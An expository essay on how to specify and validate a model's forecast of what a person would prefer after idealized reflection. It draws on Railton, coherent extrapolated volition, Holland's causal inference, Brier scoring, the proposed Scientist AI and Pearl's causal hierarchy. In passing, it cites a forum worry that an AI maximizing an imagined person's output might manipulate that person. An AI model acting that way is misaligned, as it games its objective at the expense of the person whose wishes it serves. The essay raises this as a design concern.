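# Validating predictions of counterfactual preferences that can never be observed

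## What is being predicted, and why it is never observed

A counterfactual preference is what a person would want under conditions that do not hold, such as knowing more than she does or having a year to think instead of an afternoon. Families guess at such preferences when a relative can no longer speak, and a model with enough data about people could estimate them. We normally validate a forecast by waiting for the event, but these estimates are hard to check because the preference would form only under conditions that never arise, so no one can observe it.

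Suppose Ana is writing her will, and a model estimates a 0.7 probability that, after a year of informed reflection, she would want half her estate to go to charity. Ana has a job and two children and will sign the will next month, so the year of reflection will not happen.

Ana's *reflective verdict* is the answer she would give at the end of the year, and her *starting verdict* is the answer she gives now. The *reflection procedure* specifies how long she reflects, what information she gets, who helps her and what protects her from pressure. Different procedures may lead to different reflective verdicts. The *predictor* is the model that assigns probabilities to reflective verdicts.

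The reflective verdict matters because the starting verdict may be a poor guide to what Ana cares about. She may have the tax rules wrong, or she may have answered in ten minutes because the solicitor was waiting. In *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), which reprints his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", Railton observes that his own wants frequently reflect "ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration", and that a want he would disown if he knew more is hardly a guide to what is good for him. He therefore imagines an adviser, A+, who is person A with full information about himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. In the passage that the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances. He does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because becoming A+ can itself change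 a person's wants. An A+ who knows everything has no use for a library card, but A may need one badly. For Ana, the question is what a better-informed Ana would want done with the estate of the Ana who is signing the will.

Railton also claims that such advice determines what is good for A. This claim is still disputed, and Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* is a recent objection to it. Someone validating a predictor does not need to settle this dispute, because whether 0.7 is a good estimate of Ana's verdict does not depend on how much authority the verdict has over her.

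*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to AI. Its character Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as those wishes agree. He also defines some rough quantities. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred's distance is short because he would change his request if he saw inside box B, so anyone can check the prediction by opening the box in front of him. Nobody can show Ana the end of her year in the same way. *Spread* is how unpredictable or random an extrapolated wish is. A figure of 0.7 for Ana could therefore mean that the predictor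 lacks information about her, or that the year could go either way depending on whom she meets and what she reads.

### Potential outcomes and Holland's problem

Statisticians have a notation for what would happen under a condition, whether or not the condition occurs. In the version that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, takes from the statistician Donald Rubin, a unit $u$ (a person, a plot of land) can receive a treatment $t$ or a control $c$. It has two potential outcomes: $Y_t(u)$, its response if it receives the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$, its response if it receives the control. Let $t$ be the year of informed reflection, $c$ an ordinary year, and $Y$ the answer at the end, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose, for the moment, a trial in which some people do spend the year:

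| Person | Spends the year reflecting? | $Y_t$: answer after reflection | $Y_c$: answer after an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | ? | 0 |
| Ben | no | ? | 1 |
| Carla | yes | 1 | ? |
| Dev | yes | 0 | ? |

The table omits starting verdicts because all four people give them before the year begins, so they pose no difficulty. The effect of the year on Ana is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$ with Ana as $u$, and her row, like every other, lacks one of the two terms. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. According to the textbook section *Problem of causal inference*, at least 50 per cent of the information needed for an individual effect is missing.

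The predictor's task is narrower than Holland's in one respect. Its 0.7 concerns only $Y_t$ for Ana, not the difference between her two outcomes, so a year of reflection by Ana would reveal the value being predicted. For a prediction about Carla, that value is already in the table.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that usually can't be tested. One, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes that units are stable or alike. Someone who flicks a light switch believes she knows what the room would have been like had she left the switch alone, because the lamp has behaved the same way before and an earlier flick doesn't affect it. Holland calls these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience. Neither looks safe for people thinking about their wills. Ana's answer may depend on whether she is asked before or after a death in the family,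 and once she has given an answer, she may stick to it.

Another version of the scientific solution, unit homogeneity, treats two units as interchangeable. A researcher would find a woman of Ana's age, means and family who has spent the year thinking, and take her answer as Ana's. Laboratory scientists make this assumption plausible by preparing specimens until they look identical in every relevant respect. Researchers cannot prepare people this way, and two women who match on everything a researcher records may still differ in what they would prefer after a year of thought.

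The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of each individual's. Suppose 200 people are assigned by coin flip either to spend a year reflecting or to have an ordinary year. Afterward, 62 of the 100 reflectors answer yes, compared with 48 of the 100 others, so the estimated average effect is 14 percentage points. This estimate depends on random assignment. If people chose for themselves, those already inclined to give might be the ones who signed up, and the reflectors' answers would no longer estimate what everyone would say after a year of reflection.

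The average effect may be of limited use for Ana. Holland warns that when effects vary and one particular unit is of interest, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". It would apply to her if the effect were the same for everyone (Holland's assumption of constant effect), but that is impossible here because one person's yes-or-no answer can change only by 1, 0 or −1, not by 0.14. The 14 points could come from the year turning 14 people in 100 to yes and none to no, or from it turning 52 to yes and 38 to no. The trial does supply a base rate. If 62 per cent of people from Ana's population say yes after the year, a figure of 0.7 for Ana implies that something about her puts her above the average, and one can ask what that is.

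### Where the analogy with a trial breaks

Both of Holland's solutions require somebody to have taken the treatment, as some people do in a drug trial. Nobody has completed an idealized procedure like Railton's, so the $Y_t$ column is entirely blank. One therefore can't substitute a similar person's answer for Ana's, or average the answers of a group who completed the procedure.

Idealized reflection may also not be a treatment. Holland holds that only things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments can be causes. Practical and ethical obstacles do not disqualify a cause, so a year with briefings and advisers qualifies, however expensive it would be. Unlimited powers of thought may not qualify. Holland excludes a unit's attributes from the list of causes because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit, and a mind with unlimited powers may well be a different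 unit from Ana.

Even the modest version raises a difficulty that Holland discusses with the sentence "She did well on the exam because she studied for it." Because studying is voluntary, it is unclear what it would mean for an experimenter to expose someone to it, though the experimenter could perhaps prevent it. Counting hours of "nose in book" only measures an attribute of the person. Reflection raises the same difficulty, since Ana can be given time, documents and people to talk to and may still spend the year thinking about something else. It therefore makes sense to let $t$ stand for what Ana receives, which is why a reflection procedure lists time, information, help and safeguards but not her thoughts.

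How badly a prediction lacks evidence depends on how far anyone has got with the procedure. Three grades are worth keeping apart:

- Unobserved for this person but observed for others. Ana skips a weekend of briefings that 300 other people attend. This is Holland's problem in its ordinary form, and both of his solutions are open.
- Observed only in shorter form. Nobody has gone through the procedure as stated, but some people have reflected for a weekend or a month, perhaps with poorer information. Their recorded verdicts are *partial observations*. Using them takes a further assumption about how verdicts would go on changing, or stop changing, with more time and better help.
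- Observed for no one. Railton's A+ is the clear case. People can learn more than they knew, but it is doubtful that a month with good briefing papers is a small sample of having full information and unlimited imagination.

Ana's question belongs to the middle grade, assuming nobody has carried out her year as specified. It would belong to the last grade if "informed" were changed to "fully informed."

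### The predictor and its score

Ana's predictor is imaginary, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that could take questions of this kind. It is non-agentic, meaning it is meant to explain the world rather than pursue goals in it. Its world model generates theories to account for the data, and its inference machine answers questions with probabilities.

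*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the design, centred on a component that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The statement must be something that can be true or false. The statement that Yoshua prefers red to other colours qualifies, but "Red is the best color" does not. "Half an estate ought to go to charity" would presumably fail too. "Ana would answer yes after the stated year" has a better chance, provided the year is described precisely enough to make the sentence true or false.

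The 2026 design's treatment of evidence also suits the problem. If Ana remarks that everything should go to her children, the data records that she said so, and her actual preference remains a hidden variable for the system to infer. Bengio and colleagues treat agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and hold that we can generally do no better than infer their probability. An answer that Ana never gives seems to belong in the same category. This is still a design, and the 2026 paper states what preparing the data must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm for it.

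LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plainer account from an organisation where Bengio works, gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. By the next morning, anyone will be able to check that prediction against the weather. LawZero's stated training target is well-calibrated predictions. Predictions are *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of all the statements given 0.7 should turn out true. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction such as Ana's 0.7 can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

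Calibration is also cheap to achieve. If 60 per cent of people would answer yes after reflection, a predictor that returns 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about Ana in particular. Forecasters therefore use a *proper scoring rule*, a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 or 0 and lower scores are better:

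$$
(p - y)^2.
$$

A forecast of 0.7 scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the answer is yes and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it is no. Suppose the true chance of yes is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 then expects $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. One who exaggerates to 0.9 expects $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, and one who retreats to 0.5 also expects 0.25. In general, with a true chance $q$, the expected score is

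$$
(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q),
$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The term $q(1-q)$ is what remains when the forecaster has the chance exactly right.

The score is also lower, and so better, when a predictor distinguishes between people. The predictor that returns 0.6 for everyone averages 0.24. If another predictor returns 0.9 for one half of the same population and 0.3 for the other half, and both frequencies are correct, it is just as well calibrated but averages 0.15.

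All of these calculations need a value for $y$. Ana's forecast would score 0.09 or 0.49, but we can never find out which. A predictor may have an excellent record on rain and elections, where the outcomes can be observed. Treating that record as evidence of accuracy on reflective verdicts requires an assumption much like Holland's unit homogeneity, applied to questions instead of people.

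## Stating the prediction so that it has an answer

Whether a prediction about Ana has a right answer is a separate question from whether anyone can learn that answer. Suppose the prediction is "Ana would want half her estate to go to charity if she thought about it." She thinks about it for a weekend and says no. Someone who meant a year of thought can reply that the prediction still stands. If she still says no after a year, someone who meant thought with perfect knowledge can reply the same way. No observation could count against the prediction, because it doesn't specify how long Ana would think or what she would know.

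Writing on AI often leaves the counterfactual vague. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection". The phrase works as a placeholder in an argument about decision theory, but it is too vague for anyone to score a forecast of that judgment.

### What has to be fixed

| Item | What goes wrong if it stays open |
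|---|---|
| Person and date | Ana at 45 and Ana at 60 may answer differently, and both are Ana |
| Question | "Half the estate" may be before or after tax, and small changes of wording or order can change verdicts |
| Procedure | "Informed" may mean a tax leaflet or everything there is to know |
| Length and stopping rule | A forecaster can always claim that she had not thought for long enough |
| Influence | A verdict that her children or a charity talked her into may count for one assessor and not for another |
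| Output | A single verdict and a probability of that verdict are different claims |

With those gaps filled, the prediction about Ana might read:

> Suppose that on 1 November 2026 Ana postpones signing her will and for the next year has every Friday free, on full pay, to consider it. She receives a written briefing on inheritance tax, her own finances and the records of five charities. Once a month she meets a solicitor whom no beneficiary pays. Her children and the charities may answer her questions but may not raise the subject. She never sees a forecast of her answer. Everything else goes as it otherwise would. On 1 November 2027, alone and in writing, she answers this question: "Given your circumstances on 1 November 2026, should the will you were then about to sign leave half your estate, after debts and tax, to charity?" She ticks "yes", "no" or "no settled answer", with predicted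 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

The question refers back to 2026 for the same reason that Railton has his adviser speak for the actual self. If one of Ana's children fell ill during the year, the Ana of 2027 might want everything to go to that child. That would be sensible for her, but it wouldn't be a guide to the will that the actual Ana is about to sign. The statement still has gaps. For example, it doesn't cover what happens if Ana dies in June, and a careful assessor would add a rule for that. It only has to be complete enough that two assessors who watched the year would agree on which box she had ticked.

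The forecast itself belongs on the list of possible influences, because Ana might go along with the 0.7 or defy it on purpose if she saw it. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a prediction as an intervention on the world, so that their system can estimate the effects of publishing a given number. Several numbers may then each come true if published. Keeping the forecast from Ana avoids this problem. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant raises a related worry, asking whether an AI whose goal is to maximize whatever number an imagined person would output might find a way to make that person output something easy to maximize. A predictor that gains nothing from any particular verdict has no such incentive, but the example shows why a specification should include what the predictor's output may affect.

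The form has a third box because Ana may not have a yes or no answer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may share no common scale. Ana may have no such scale for weighing what she owes her children against what she could do for strangers. With only two boxes, she would have to invent a ranking, and the form would record it as her considered view.

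The prediction is about what Ana would tick at the end of the year, so their argument doesn't undermine it, even if she has not yet constructed a preference for a model to detect. If she would construct her answer in August, the predictor has to forecast that construction, which may well be harder than detecting a preference she already has.

### Procedures that could disagree

Ana's year is one procedure among many. Three better-known ones imagine much more ambitious reflection:

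| Proposal | Who reflects | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton's adviser | Ana with full information and unlimited powers of thought | Her knowledge and reasoning | What she would want the actual Ana to want |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Ana, and in the full proposal everyone | Knowledge, speed of thought and character, in the direction she wishes | A wish, acted on where people's wishes agree |
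| Christiano's formalization | A mathematical model of one human brain | Its surroundings and the time it has | A utility function, which scores possible worlds |

Yudkowsky's proposal needs a little more detail before anyone can compare it with the others. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists ways to extrapolate a person's decision-making, including knowing more, having more self-control and having time to consider more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". That proviso is sensible, but someone still has to decide which arguments count as hacking rather than persuasion.

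Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, went furthest towards precision. "Indirect normativity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way of arriving at values instead of listing them. According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Christiano defines a model of a single human brain and an environment in which it can reflect for a very long time. The output of that process is the utility function. If the definition succeeds, it picks out one function even though nobody can compute it, much as a digit of pi has a value before anyone works it out. Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible". He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and he later moved away from defining goals through counterfactuals.

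These procedures could easily give different answers about Ana's will. Railton's adviser knows how much money her children will need, and may advise her to give if they will be comfortable. Extrapolated volition depends on the person she wishes she were. Wishing she were more generous to strangers favors yes, while wishing she were a more devoted mother may favor no. The brain model in Christiano's environment has centuries to think alone, whereas Ana in the one-year procedure still has lunch with her children on Sundays. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 could all be right, because each is about the result of a different procedure.

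### Objections to the fully informed self

Two philosophers have argued that the most demanding procedure has no coherent result. David Sobel (1994) asks how one adviser could learn what every life open to a person would be like. Reading reports may not be enough, because some things have to be lived to be understood. The adviser could live the lives one after another, but the earlier lives would affect how the adviser experienced the later ones, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. In Sobel's example, someone who had just lived a dozen other lives could not experience an Amish life as an Amish person does. Alternatively, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is then unclear from what standpoint the adviser would compare the lives, or why a mind in that condition would be a good judge.

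Connie Rosati (1995) questions who the adviser is. People understand facts through their own temperament and concerns, and the traits that let someone appreciate one way of life may keep her from appreciating another. An Ana who could fully appreciate both a life of ambition and a life of renunciation would need incompatible traits. Even if this Ana acquired them, the actual Ana could reasonably ask why a stranger's opinion should decide anything for her.

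Defenders can scale the ideal down. Ana doesn't need to have lived as a nun to decide about her will, and correcting her mistake about the tax rules is an improvement on almost anyone's view. Defenders can also accept some vagueness, since some men are bald even though "bald" has no exact boundary. If nearly every plausible version of an informed Ana would refuse to leave the estate to a fraudulent charity, it hardly matters that they disagree about the exact share for an honest one. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on what goals to give a very capable machine, recommends this family of theories as a promising approach. These replies seem good enough when the ideal is a year with briefing papers. They help Railton's A+ much less, because removing the demand for full information removes most of what made A+ distinctive.

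People who find these theories attractive raise another difficulty, which is that choosing the procedure is itself a value judgment. This applies to modest procedures too. Suppose a philanthropist's memoir contains no false statements and turns most of its readers into enthusiastic donors. Should it go on Ana's reading list? Before reading it, she may call it propaganda, and afterwards she may say that it opened her eyes. More information about the memoir doesn't settle the matter, because she can agree before and after reading it about what it contains and how it affects readers.

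Letting Ana choose the procedure may not work, because she may be torn about that too, or may choose badly, for instance by ruling out any document that might upset her. Using the procedure she would choose after reflecting requires someone to specify what kind of reflection counts. Her endorsing the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, because a skilled brainwasher can make people grateful for being brainwashed.

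Most reasonable procedures may give much the same answer, as defenders can hope, but whether they do is an empirical matter and may vary by question. The objection is less damaging to validating a predictor than to a theory of what is good, because the validator needs only a stated procedure, which need not be the only correct one. Each forecast should still state its procedure, and it makes sense to ask for forecasts under several defensible ones. If Ana's probability of a yes is between 0.65 and 0.75 with or without the memoir, the choice of procedure hardly affects the forecast. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when the memoir comes off the list, the answer depends largely on what the list's author chose to include.

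### When to stop

Ana's year ends on a date, which looks arbitrary, but the more natural rule has a flaw. If she stopped once her views fit together and she no longer felt any urge to change them, the end state would be judged only by the standards she held at the end, as Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. That rule doesn't refer to the values she started with, so all anyone would know about the result is that it is stable.

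Errors make this worse, because a process that halts at the first stable point can reach that point by mistake and then stay there. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two values is hard, but it becomes easy if the person drops one of them at any moment, and the dropped value is then unlikely to return. Ana could settle her conflict in the third week by ceasing to care about strangers, and her views would be consistent for the remaining forty-nine weeks.

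Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the self-consistency rule an exact form. Let $J$ be a procedure for answering a question, and let $RJ$ be the answer a person reaches when she may consult $J$ while she thinks. If

$$
J = RJ,
$$

further reflection leaves the answer unchanged, and she has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such $J$ exists, provided $J$ may answer at random.

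The guarantee does not ensure that an equilibrium is unique or that it reflects Ana's view about charity. Suppose Ana is contrary and always gives the opposite of $J$'s answer. If $J$ answers yes with probability $p$, she answers yes with probability $1 - p$, and the two match only at $p = 0.5$. This is a valid equilibrium, but it reflects her contrariness more than any view about charity. If she is instead deferential and repeats $J$'s answer, every $p$ from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another.

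Armstrong suggests keeping the process close to its starting point, or working out what bad end states look like and steering away from them. A commenter on his post proposes that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality simpler, which would stop Ana from just deleting a value. Another commenter doubts that anyone can separate "more consistent" from "less complex". Another option is to fix a list of arguments for and against in advance, and to stop when none of them changes her view any more. This tests her answer against something other than her own approval, although someone must still write the list. Although a calendar date may fall while Ana is halfway through changing her mind, it is a simpler stopping point because everyone will agree on when it arrives.

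### Stalnaker, Lewis and a year that could go either way

Even a completely specified prediction leaves room for chance during the year. In March, Ana might sit beside a hospice nurse on a train and come away determined to give, or she might miss the train. Nothing about Ana or the procedure determines which would happen, so it is an open question whether there is still a fact about what she would have answered.

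Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed the standard logics of such conditionals, disagree. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. To assess "if Ana had the year, she would tick yes", they consider the worlds where she has the year but that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world.

Stalnaker's 1968 account evaluates the conditional at a single closest world. Ana either ticks yes there or does not, so either "she would tick yes" or "she would not tick yes" must be true. Lewis, in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, allows several worlds to tie for closest. "She would tick yes" is then true only if she ticks yes in all of them, and "she would not tick yes" only if she does so in none. If she ticks yes in only some of them, both sentences are false, though Lewis would accept that she *might* tick yes and might not.

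An example that goes back to Quine shows the appeal of each view. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would they both have been Italian, or both French? Neither answer seems closer to the truth, which favours Lewis. Yet it also seems that it would have been one or the other, which favours Stalnaker. Stalnaker later dealt with ties by allowing the selection of a world to be indeterminate, so that one of the two answers is true whichever world one selects, but nothing settles which answer it is.

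The dispute affects what 0.7 can mean. For Stalnaker, it can be the probability that a hidden $y$, Ana's answer in the selected world, is yes. When the selection is indeterminate, 0.7 is better read as the total weight of the eligible worlds in which she ticks yes.

On Lewis's view, if Ana might or might not tick yes if she had the year, then "Ana would tick yes" and "Ana would not tick yes" are both false. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to her being able to go either way should therefore give both sentences probability 0, which will look broken to anyone who expects the two numbers to add up to 1. The 0.7 has to go inside the conditional, as in "If Ana had the year, there would be a 0.7 chance that she ticked yes." This can be true on Lewis's view, provided the closest worlds agree about the chance.

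It is therefore safer to ask for a distribution over verdicts than for the one verdict she would give. The distribution is meaningful on either view. It also leaves room for a predictor to separate what it doesn't know from what the year leaves open. Suppose one predictor is sure that Ana's chance of a yes is 0.7. Another thinks it equally likely that the chance is 0.9 or 0.5. Both report 0.7 for her single answer. If Ana could somehow go through the year twice, independently, the first would give $0.7^2 = 0.49$ to two yeses, and the second would give

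$$
0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.53.
$$

More information about Ana could help the second predictor. It wouldn't help the first, if the first is right.

*By Which It May Be Judged*, an essay by Yudkowsky, takes a more mechanical view of counterfactuals. To find out whether somebody else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not, one computes the result from an accurate causal model. For Ana, this would mean changing the model so that she gets her Fridays and her solicitor, then running it forward. The result is a single answer if the model is deterministic and its starting state is complete, and a distribution if the model includes chance events or its starting state leaves out something such as the train timetable. In the discussion under *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, one commenter objects that what people would think in such scenarios is not territory, because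 it does not exist. But that argument would also rule out saying what a bridge would have done under a heavier lorry, which engineers do routinely.

Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics agree about anyone who actually completes the procedure. Carla spent the year reflecting and said yes. Both logics count the actual world as the closest world to itself, so "if Carla had the year, she would say yes" is true and $y = 1$. A validator can therefore score forecasts about people like Carla without choosing between the two logics, a choice that matters only for people like Ana.

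### Value claims in the Scientist AI design

Scientist AI's predictor takes only statements that are true or false, and philosophers disagree about whether claims about what is good can be either. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking a side by having the training data record who asserted what. "Torture is wrong" becomes "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", which everyone can agree is either true or false. They add that if the moral claim itself has a truth value, the system has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". They limit their accuracy argument to claims with determinate truth values.

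This limit matters because another part of the design has the system treat "x is true" as a hidden variable whenever somebody asserts x, so that it explains why people say things instead of merely imitating them. That works well for "the river flooded in 1953", but for "giving half is good" the variable may have no value to infer, and the accuracy argument doesn't cover a probability attached to it.

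"Ana would tick yes" fits within the limit more easily, because it describes an event involving a pen and a form and can be true even if nothing is good or bad. But if Stalnaker is right and the selection of a world is indeterminate, the sentence may have no determinate truth value. If Lewis is right, it has one, but it is false whenever the year could go either way. A statement about the chance of a yes avoids both problems, as long as the procedure is specific enough to fix that chance.

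A forecast could pass this test and still be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues claim that, for statements nobody can observe, the system correctly estimates whether the posterior probability lies inside or outside a given range, provided it has enough computation. The posterior is the probability that the data and the system's starting assumptions together support. A system could therefore be right that the posterior for Ana saying yes is above 0.6, while that posterior is badly wrong about Ana because the data contain too little about people who have had a year to think.

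## Working out what any data could establish

If the data contain too little about people who have had a year to think, collecting more would help with some claims, but no amount would be enough for others. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix a single value for it, and *partially identified* when they would only confine it to a range. It makes sense to work out first whether a quantity is identified, because a small study can't answer a question that the same kind of study couldn't answer with unlimited participants.

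### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what to expect after seeing something else. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody acted. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary drug to show how much observational, interventional and counterfactual answers can differ. In the records, 74 per cent of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 per cent would survive if no one were. The drug looks effective in the records because doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that appears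 only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, and the answer is about 2 per cent.

For reflection, the three questions might be:

- Do people who think longer about their wills leave more to charity?
- What would people like Ana answer if someone gave them the year?
- Ana had an ordinary year and still says no at the end of it. What would she have said after a year of reflection?

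A forecast for Ana belongs to the second level if it uses only what was known before the year began, such as her age and her starting verdict. It belongs to the third if it also uses evidence from the ordinary year she actually had. Suppose she remarks in June that she is glad the children will get everything. She said this without the Fridays and the solicitor, so using it requires a view about how her answers with and without them are related, and nobody ever sees both. A validator can avoid this by allowing the predictor only evidence from before the procedure would have started.

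### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives the rule that a question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard turned this rule into a theorem about structural causal models. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which computes it from other variables and from background factors outside the model.

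A complete model answers questions at all three levels, and its counterfactual answers together determine the rest. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving down the levels as a kind of projection that loses some information. The theorem shows that for almost every model, there is another that agrees with it on everything at the lower of two levels but disagrees on something at the higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

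One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples can be adapted to reflection. Suppose half of the people who have an ordinary weekend say yes at the end of it, and so do half of those who spend the weekend reflecting. A model in which reflection changes nobody's answer and a model in which it reverses everybody's both predict this result, so no trial of this kind can distinguish them, however large it is. But the models disagree about Eva, who reflected and said no. The first implies that she would also have said no after an ordinary weekend, and the second that she would have said yes. In the original example, a patient took a treatment and died, and the two models give probabilities of 0 and 1 that she would have survived without it.

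According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), even with unlimited observational data on $n$ yes-or-no variables, the number of extra bits needed to specify what every intervention would do can grow with $n^2$.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It concerns what data can settle without further assumptions, and much of their field consists of finding assumptions that let data settle more. Even without those assumptions, data can settle some higher-level questions, so each one needs its own check. For example, if nobody approved of something without reflection and everybody approved with it, then reflection must have changed everybody's answer.

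### What a trial with 40 and 60 per cent can settle

Suppose researchers randomly assign people either to spend a weekend reflecting on a proposal or to have an ordinary weekend. Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who reflected approve of the proposal, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Assume the trial is large enough to ignore chance errors. The researchers can then identify the average effect of reflection on approval, which is 20 percentage points.

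How many people would reflection move from no to yes? Everyone belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Answer without reflection | Answer with reflection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes | $a$ |
| Moved to yes | no | yes | $b$ |
| Moved to no | yes | no | $c$ |
| Always no | no | no | $d$ |

The trial fixes two sums. Those who would approve without reflection make up $a + c = 0.40$, and those who would approve with it make up $a + b = 0.60$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

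$$
b - c = 0.20, \quad \text{so} \quad b = 0.20 + c.
$$

Since $c$ cannot be negative, $b$ is at least 0.20. Since $a$ cannot be negative either, $b$ is at most 0.60. Both extremes fit the data perfectly. If $b = 0.20$, then $a = 0.40$, $c = 0$ and $d = 0.40$, so reflection moves a fifth of the population and always towards yes. If $b = 0.60$, then $a = 0$, $c = 0.40$ and $d = 0$, so it reverses everyone. In general, if a share $p_0$ approves without reflection and a share $p_1$ approves with it, then

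$$
\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0) \ \le\ b \ \le\ \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0).
$$

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) recasts Pearl's levels in terms that fit this example. In those terms, the trial identifies two marginal distributions, one for each condition, while $b$ depends on the joint distribution, which describes how each person's two answers pair up. The range of $b$ matters to a forecaster who knows that someone said no after an ordinary weekend, because the probability that this person would have said yes after reflecting is $b/0.60$, which could be anything from a third to 1.

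Assuming that reflection never moves anyone from yes to no narrows the range to a single value, because then $c = 0$ and $b = 0.20$. That assumption may be plausible for a proposal whose only drawback is a common misunderstanding. It is much less plausible for wills, where reflection may remind one person of the poor and another of her daughter's mortgage.

Information about subgroups can narrow the range without any such assumption. Suppose half of the participants are parents, whose approval rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and the others stay at 70 per cent. The overall figures are still 40 and 60 per cent. The formula gives between 40 and 50 per cent for parents and between 0 and 30 per cent for the others, so the share for the whole population lies between 20 and 40 per cent. Researchers can use any characteristic they record before the weekend in this way.

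### Asking the same people twice

The most useful such characteristic may be the person's own starting verdict. Suppose researchers ask 100 reflectors before the weekend and again after it:

| Before | Yes afterwards | No afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 said yes | 30 | 10 |
| 60 said no | 30 | 30 |

Thirty people changed their answers from no to yes. To conclude that reflection changed the answers of 30 per cent, one must assume that everyone would have repeated their first answer after an ordinary weekend. This is Holland's assumption of temporal stability. A piece of news or a misread question can make it false.

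Researchers can test the assumption by asking the people in the other group twice as well. Suppose 60 in 100 start at no, and 6 of them say yes after an ordinary weekend, while 34 of the 40 who start at yes say yes again. Twelve people have changed their answers without reflecting, so stability fails. Researchers can still apply the formula separately to each starting verdict. Among those who started at no, approval afterwards is 10 per cent without reflection and 50 per cent with it, so reflection moved between 40 and 50 per cent of them, or 24 to 30 people. Among those who started at yes, the figures are 85 and 75 per cent, so reflection kept between 0 and 15 per cent of them, or up to 6 people, at yes when they would have switched to no over an ordinary weekend.

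The share whose final answer would be no without reflection and yes with it is therefore between 24 and 36 per cent. With one answer per person, the range was 20 to 60 per cent. If nobody in the group that didn't reflect had changed her answer, the data would have put the share at exactly 30 per cent.

However, if people stick to an answer once they have given it, these results may not hold for anyone researchers don't ask beforehand.

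### Behaviour, preferences and mistakes

Now suppose researchers had a complete record of what Ana would do in every situation. They might try to infer her preferences from it, much as *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward function, a score for each possible action in each situation, from the agent's behavior. Researchers usually assume that the agent pursues its reward well, apart from random mistakes.

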